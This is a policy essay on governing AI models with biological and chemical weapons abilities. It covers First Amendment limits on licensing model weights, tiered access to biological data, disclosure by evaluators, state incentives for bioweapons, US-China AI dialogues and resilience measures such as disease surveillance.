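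Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models are "pure speech" because of their contents and how developers make them. If so, courts would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do. Preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, but the second requirement would be harder to meet if an equally capable Chinese model were free to download. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also defends broad protection, partly on the ground that people have a right to receive information.

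Rozenshtein seems right about most uses of weights, since a hospital that downloads a model wants to run it. But Fletcher relied on evidence of how cryptographers actually used code, and AI researchers could offer similar evidence. Some of them study weights to find out how a model works, and *Deep Ignorance* released its weights so that others could test its claims about safety. A court might therefore protect a small research model that a university publishes alongside a paper more readily than a company's commercial release. That distinction would make it harder to restrict biological AI models, which often come from universities.

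Research papers have a stronger claim to protection. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint". Their paper, *Governing AI R&D*, looks for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

### What a lawful licence would need

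Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that Congress or an agency should build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, even though nobody knows whether model weights are speech. This is sensible, because the protections would also help a developer facing a slow or arbitrary official, and without them a court might strike down the scheme just when the government needed it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

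Fletcher took her requirements for licensing schemes from an older Supreme Court case on film censorship. Suppose Congress required a licence before anyone published the weights of a model with strong biological abilities. To meet her requirements, the scheme would need roughly the following:

1. **Public criteria.** The agency would have to state which abilities count and how it measures them. "Consistent with national security" would be too vague.
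2. **A short deadline.** If the agency hadn't decided by then, the developer could publish.
3. **The burden on the government.** To block a release, the agency would have to go to court and prove that the model was dangerous.
4. **A quick ruling.** A judge could read sensitive test results in private, ideally with a cleared lawyer present for the developer.

A short deadline would rule out laboratory trials, as the 30-day limit on access to covered models already does. The developer would probably also argue, as Morland did, that the dangerous material was already public. Warren checked that claim and concluded that the core of Morland's article was not public. A judge today could check the developer's claim by measuring the model's marginal uplift over models that anyone can already download.

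Existing law falls well short of this. The 2018 export control statute exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review, a defect Fletcher also found in the 1990s rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing covered models a "de facto" licensing system, but a court might not treat it as a licence because it is formally voluntary. A developer that felt pressured to join would also have trouble challenging the framework's criteria, because it would not be allowed to show them to anyone.

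### Restricting the data instead

A developer can avoid the question of whether weights are speech by voluntarily limiting what its model learns. The developers of Evo 2 left some viruses out of its training data but kept those that infect bacteria, which doctors hope to use against drug-resistant infections. In the developers' own tests, the model did poorly on the viruses they had left out.

Fine-tuning has since restored some of the missing abilities because the viral data was public. In the ESM-2 experiment, this cost about $80. Leaving data out of a model therefore works only while the data is hard to get.

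Some biosecurity researchers propose controlling access to biological data by sorting it into levels, much as laboratories have safety levels for the organisms they handle. Nearly all of it would stay open. The highest levels would contain the small share of data that connects a pathogen's genetic sequence to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. A scientist would need approval to use this data, and might have to analyse it on a secure server without taking a copy.

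The bird flu dispute was an early trial of this idea, and it went badly. Someone would still have to decide whether a virologist in Indonesia has a legitimate need, and countries that supply samples could still object to being shut out of the results. Secure servers make the technical side easier than it was in 2012, and the data portal in the Web of Biological Data Act would include checks on who gets access. The plan would work better for new data than old, since nobody can recall the viral genomes already in public databases.

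The benefit of withholding data from a state depends on how hard the data would be to reproduce. A government laboratory can easily sequence a virus, but it would need much longer to measure how thousands of variants behave. Withholding a large dataset of such measurements could therefore delay a programme in a way that withholding a single genome would not.

The Harvard study of biological threats recommends ways to govern biological data and biological AI tools. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues place these recommendations under prevention, alongside DNA screening and laboratory regulation, then devote four chapters to detecting an attack, tracing its source, responding and recovering. They also took advice on building a national "data foundry", because better biological data would help the country respond to an outbreak. The two aims conflict, since a dataset that would help scientists design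 a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus could also help someone train a dangerous model. Tiered access is a plausible compromise, provided vaccine developers can get the data quickly in an emergency.

### What evaluators keep back

People who test AI models for weapons-related abilities face the same problem on a smaller scale. A good test question may reveal what a weapons scientist needs to know, and a good answer certainly would. Publishing the questions also makes the test less reliable, because developers may train later models on them. The Virology Capabilities Test keeps its questions private, and Anthropic publishes scores and experts' ratings but not the plans participants wrote.

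| What an evaluator publishes | What outsiders can check | What a weapons programme gains |
|---|---|---|
| Only a verdict, such as "below the threshold" | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Scores, numbers of testers, and pass marks set in advance | Whether the verdict follows from the results | A hint about which model to use |
| The full design of a test with a harmless stand-in | Whether the test measures the right thing, and whether it can be repeated | Little |
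| Questions, answers and transcripts | Nearly everything | Possibly a great deal |

Hong and colleagues could publish so much about their trial with novices because they used a harmless virus. Other evaluators often publish only a verdict or a few scores when they could safely publish more. Anthropic, for instance, gave no scores with its claim that distillation passes on dangerous abilities, and the government's testing centre has stopped publishing.

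In the Progressive case, secrecy kept the defendants from answering the argument against them. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he wrote an opinion that the government classified and the defendants were not allowed to read. The bird flu board said a classified briefing had helped change its mind, so other scientists could not judge whether the reversal was sound.

Evaluators could let a few outsiders with clearances or confidentiality agreements see everything, and publish the reviewers' names and any disagreement. Reviewers of an AI test can mark the answers again and rerun the questions. They would therefore add more than opinions, which was all Warren expected from a panel of experts when he decided against appointing one. Companies could also help by fixing their pass marks before testing, so that readers would know nobody had changed them after seeing the score.

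### What secrecy costs, and what it might prevent

Secrecy can give defenders more time to prepare, which matters most in biology because vaccines take a long time to develop. Warren pointed out that a delay can matter a great deal in wartime, as when Germany deployed its V-1 and V-2 weapons too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. Nobody can withdraw a paper once others have copied it, and a state programme can make better use of it than an amateur because it has laboratories in which to repeat the experiments.

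AI strengthens the case for restriction in one respect, because a model can combine thousands of papers that are harmless separately. Reagan's officials could consider one research project at a time. The government's 1979 argument that collecting public facts can create a danger is therefore more plausible now. But the same ability makes hiding any single paper less useful, because a model may be able to work out what is missing from the rest.

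Another argument for openness is speed. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. If China had treated the sequence as sensitive, the vaccine would have come later and more people would have died. The bird flu papers offered a smaller benefit of this kind. They showed health agencies that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, though experts disagreed about how much this would improve surveillance.

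Secrecy also drives away people the country needs. In August the White House said it wanted to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields important to national security. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) notes that a year earlier the administration had complained that global talent "undercuts American workers". According to a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, current research security rules exclude talented researchers with foreign connections and cut the United States off from discoveries made elsewhere. A Chinese virologist who can't get an export licence to work in Boston may do the same research in Wuhan, where American officials will know less about it.

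Open publication has a security benefit. When a foreign scientist suddenly stops publishing after promising results, the silence is a warning sign only because scientists normally publish. If American biologists routinely withheld their results, silence would become normal and would be a much weaker warning sign.

Broad restrictions on biology aimed at state programmes would probably do more harm than good. Russia and China have their own virologists, who read journals from many countries, so the share of help that American secrecy could remove (*d* in the condition for denial) is small for most published science. The share is much larger for an expensive new dataset that exists nowhere else, or for the detailed method behind a result that other laboratories have failed to reproduce, and restricting these would affect few scientists.

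Any such restriction should also expire when it stops working. The Energy Department must continually review restricted data to see what it can release. Without a similar duty for biological data, American scientists could have to apply for permission to use results that a laboratory in Shanghai had already posted online.

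## Does treating AI weapons risk as a contest with adversaries reduce it?

Treating the risk as a contest probably helps when it leads officials to cut off an institute they have good reason to suspect, but it may backfire when it leads them to shut a whole country out of a general-purpose technology. Keeping a model from a government limits, at most, what that government can do. It doesn't reduce the government's interest in biological or chemical weapons, and may increase it.

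### Why a state would want such a weapon

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* in 2024. The collection cites a study of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Nearly half of the suspected countries therefore probably had no programme, which is a reason for caution in deciding whom to treat as an adversary.

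Nathan Paxton, the collection's editor, argues in his essay that governments seek biological weapons to serve a larger aim, such as security, prestige or the survival of the regime. He cites research on Iraq, Syria and South Africa, whose rulers looked to biological weapons partly as a defence against enemies at home. Chemical weapons have more obvious uses, because they act quickly and an attacker can aim them. They can drive soldiers out of a trench or kill a single opponent abroad.

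Biological weapons are slower and less predictable. In the same collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that a pathogen engineered to cause a pandemic has no military use, since the attacker can't control where it spreads. If they are right, the catastrophe that most worries AI companies is the one a rational government has least reason to attempt. But a government might create such a pathogen for research and lose control of it. The argument also doesn't apply to toxins or to diseases that don't spread between people.

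### What holds states back

The threat of punishment seems to deter some governments. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s but not against the American-led coalition in 1991, which had warned of a devastating response. Britain reserves the right to threaten nuclear retaliation over chemical and biological weapons. European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* calls that approach's record questionable, because governments keep accusing each other of having biological programmes. Those accusations are weak evidence of failure, since most concern possession and the threat is meant mainly to prevent attacks.

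"Deterrence by denial" means convincing an attacker that defences would make the attack fail. (It does not mean denying a country an AI model.) Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the historian of failed weapons programmes, argues in the NTI collection that biodefence is generally too weak for this, and that relying on it may encourage attackers. She would rather emphasise how costly and disappointing biological weapons have been for those who tried to make them.

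Loud warnings about AI may increase the risk by drawing adversaries' attention to these weapons. After the Taliban fell in 2001, a journalist obtained an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul. In a message on it, one of the group's leaders wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Governments have better scientific advisers than al-Qaeda did, but a leader who wants quick results may not listen to them.

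Many people also find these weapons repulsive. Michelle Bentley, another contributor, wants governments to strengthen this taboo deliberately instead of treating it as a by-product of inspections and sanctions. She points out that states work hard to hide such weapons. A state that feared only sanctions would hide them too, so it is hard to know how much of states' restraint is moral.

### How defence can look like attack

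A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then arms itself, leaving both less safe. The danger is greatest when outsiders can't tell defensive work from offensive work and attacking is easier than defending. Gregory Koblentz, who urged caution about Anthropic's September cases, thinks both conditions hold for biological weapons.

The Soviet programme is an example of the mistrust this can produce. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons programme it renounced in 1969. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991.

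Paxton applied the idea to AI in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on September 24, 2026, as the two presidents met in Washington. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival and let suspicion about one subject spread to others. Prominent Americans now say that AI might become powerful enough to end humanity, and also that the United States must keep its lead and lock China out. Paxton thinks this could change what Chinese leaders believe about American intentions, including on biological weapons, whatever reassurances Washington offers.

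Withholding help from a suspected weapons programme is arguably ordinary non-proliferation. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. The Australia Group has coordinated export controls since 1985 with no clear sign that it started an arms race. China is also preparing its own AI export controls. But Article X of the convention promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and China has long complained that Western controls obstruct this.

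Cutting off one military institute is compatible with both articles, but keeping a whole country behind in AI is much harder to reconcile with Article X. Paxton is worried about this broader policy, so he and his critics may agree about most individual cases.

The weak point in his argument is the assumption that China would respond to a contest over AI by building biological weapons rather than better chips, models or missiles. He offers no evidence that China has considered doing so. His own 2024 essay cites a study that found countries with nuclear weapons are much less likely to begin seeking biological ones. The Soviet Union is a major exception, since it expanded its biological programme while it had thousands of nuclear warheads.

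Even a small change in intentions could cancel the benefit of denial, however. If denial works perfectly but makes a state more likely to start a programme, it reduces the risk only when

*chance of a programme with denial ÷ chance without denial < chance of success with the American model ÷ chance with the rival model*

In the invented example of a state institute, the chances of success were 40% with the American model and 38% with the Chinese one. Denial would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a programme by more than about a twentieth, for example from 10% to 10.6%. If the Chinese model gave only a 20% chance of success, the chance of a programme would have to double before denial backfired. Nobody can measure a country's intentions to within half a percentage point, so this calculation can't show that Paxton is right. But denial has very little margin for error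 when the rival's model is nearly as good.

### Terrorists, insiders and accidents

A government that focuses on rival states may neglect other dangers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins, who died before any trial, would have passed a check on nationality or employer. An accident in 1979 killed more people, at least 66, when anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk.

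Some researchers still concentrate on terrorism. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong, whereas few claims about secret state programmes can be tested this way.

Despite the adversary framing, most company thresholds and uplift trials still concern novices or small groups. Officials are more likely to neglect these threats in export policy, where they may spend years perfecting rules about Chinese data centres that would make no difference to someone like Ivins.

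### Racing and restricting at once

In an interview on November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he also defended restrictions on chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Critics object that an argument that supports both racing and restriction can support almost anything.

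Racing and restriction are compatible, since both widen the gap between American and Chinese models, but each needs its own evidence. Racing can leave less time for safety tests, and restriction encourages China to do without American products. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it was building its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. An official who cites CBRN weapons to justify a chip rule should be able to say which step of a weapons programme the rule would slow.

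Treating the risk as a contest with adversaries also suits large companies, which can afford vetting teams, staff with clearances and lawyers who understand export control. A university that publishes a protein model has none of these. But large companies also build the most capable general-purpose models, so it is reasonable for most of the rules to apply to them. A publicly funded service that vetted biologists once, for every developer, would reduce large companies' advantage over smaller developers.

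### Nationality as evidence

Paxton notes that when Anthropic tried to judge researchers' intent, it considered factors such as their country of origin, the credibility of their institution and whether they had hidden their identity. It's reasonable to give country of origin some weight, because a few governments probably have offensive programmes, but it can't justify much suspicion of an individual. If one biologist in 100,000 worked on weapons, and those from a certain country were ten times as likely to, 9,999 out of 10,000 biologists from that country would still be innocent.

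The United States made this mistake before with the Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018 as a campaign against economic espionage and led to prosecutions of academics over undisclosed Chinese ties. Several of the cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022 after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. The institutional evidence Koblentz would look for is more informative than nationality, and it applies equally to a foreign citizen at a Boston hospital and an American working for a front company.

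### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the technical experts the United States sent and the political and foreign policy officials China sent. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results modest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover AI help in making new ones.

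Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that Bessent said the dialogue would aim to stop powerful models from spreading "to non-state actors", while Beijing gave no details. American policy documents treat China as an adversary, but American officials proposed to talk to it mostly about terrorists. That is a sensible place to start, because both governments want to keep weapons from small groups and neither is likely to discuss its own military laboratories.

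After the Washington summit in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump and Xi also agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, but that agreement was separate from AI (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

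The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they differed widely over international rules.

Neither Berkowitz's story on September nor AsiaOne's on Shenzhen mentions biological or chemical weapons. The Shenzhen promise would do little about them, because when a virologist consults a model, a human is already making the decisions. Unofficial talks have gone further. Brookings' *From Geneva*, an interview with a participant in seven years of unofficial US-China meetings, covers shared concerns about AI and biological risks.

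The incident channel could still be useful for biology. Washington might call Beijing about a terrorist group that was using a Chinese open-weight model, or about a laboratory leak that the other side could mistake for an attack. The two governments would have to agree in advance that the channel covers such events. Washington would be unlikely to call about a suspicious Chinese military institute, since the call would reveal what American intelligence knew.

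Shared testing has developed mostly among American allies and partners. The American and British institutes tested two models together in 2024, and that November ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China, formed an international network of AI safety institutes. CAISI tested Chinese models without China's cooperation, by downloading their weights. As a modest first step, the United States and China could each run the same test on their own models, using a harmless stand-in for weapons work, and exchange the scores. Neither would have to reveal a model's weights or any dangerous answers.

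### Checking a treaty without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to propose ways of strengthening it, including verification. In December 2024 the group couldn't agree even on two less controversial bodies, one to review new science and one to organise assistance, because any member can block a decision. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but a year later the convention still had no inspectors.

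Tristan Volpe explains in the NTI collection that verification is so difficult because so much biotechnology is dual-use. An inspector would have to look closely at many ordinary laboratories and drug companies, which would worry about exposing their commercial secrets. A uranium enrichment plant is much easier to recognise.

NTI has proposed a pilot project to test whether AI can detect signs of a weapons programme in public information. Such a system could read far more papers, patents and purchasing records than human analysts can. But weapons work is so rare that most of the system's alarms would be false, as with a company's classifier. China and Russia would also have little reason to trust results from an American model on an American server. An open-weight model would be better for this purpose, since every member could run it on the same data and check the result.

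### Measures that work whoever the attacker is

A government can also prepare for an attack without knowing who might carry it out. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call their version of this approach "deterrence by resilience". Good preparation would leave an attacker with less to gain, and being able to trace an outbreak would make punishment more likely. This is close to the deterrence by denial that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises, and her objection applies here too, since weak defences won't discourage anyone. But unlike an empty threat, better preparation still saves lives if deterrence fails.

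Early detection is especially valuable for a contagious disease. If infections double every five days, and health agencies notice the outbreak 15 days sooner, they start with one-eighth as many infections:

*2^(−15 ÷ 5) = 1/8*

| Measure | Against an amateur | Against a state programme | Against an accident or natural outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying access to American models | Useful if open models are clearly weaker | A delay of months, if comparable models follow | None |
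| Disease surveillance | Earlier response | Earlier response | Earlier response |
| Attribution | Helps police find the attacker | Makes punishment more credible | Can show that nobody attacked |
| Vaccines and drugs | Strong against familiar agents | Weaker, since a state can choose an agent they don't cover | Often strong |
| Masks and air filtration | Reduce exposure to many airborne agents | Same, if people have them in time | Same |

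Unlike vaccines, masks and air filters work before anyone has identified the disease. They also help against some toxins, for which surveillance that tracks contagion is less useful. Attributing an attack is harder because investigators may need months to trace an unfamiliar organism, and a government that can't publish its evidence may fail to persuade other countries.

Resilience measures can still create a security dilemma. A country planning a biological attack would want to vaccinate its own troops first, so a secret military vaccine programme might alarm a rival. Publishing the research and offering the vaccine to other countries would make the programme look less threatening, but an attacker could also learn which agents to avoid.

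These measures also offer much less protection against nuclear weapons. Shelters and medical supplies can save some people, but no health system could make a nuclear attack tolerable. Controlling uranium and plutonium is a much better defence.

The case for spending more on resilience to biological weapons is strong even if AI adds less to the danger than companies fear, because the same preparations help against natural outbreaks. Yet in August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA technology had produced some of the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines. Governments may prefer denying adversaries access to AI models partly because AI companies and their customers bear most of the cost, whereas disease surveillance and stockpiles need public money every year, including years without an outbreak.
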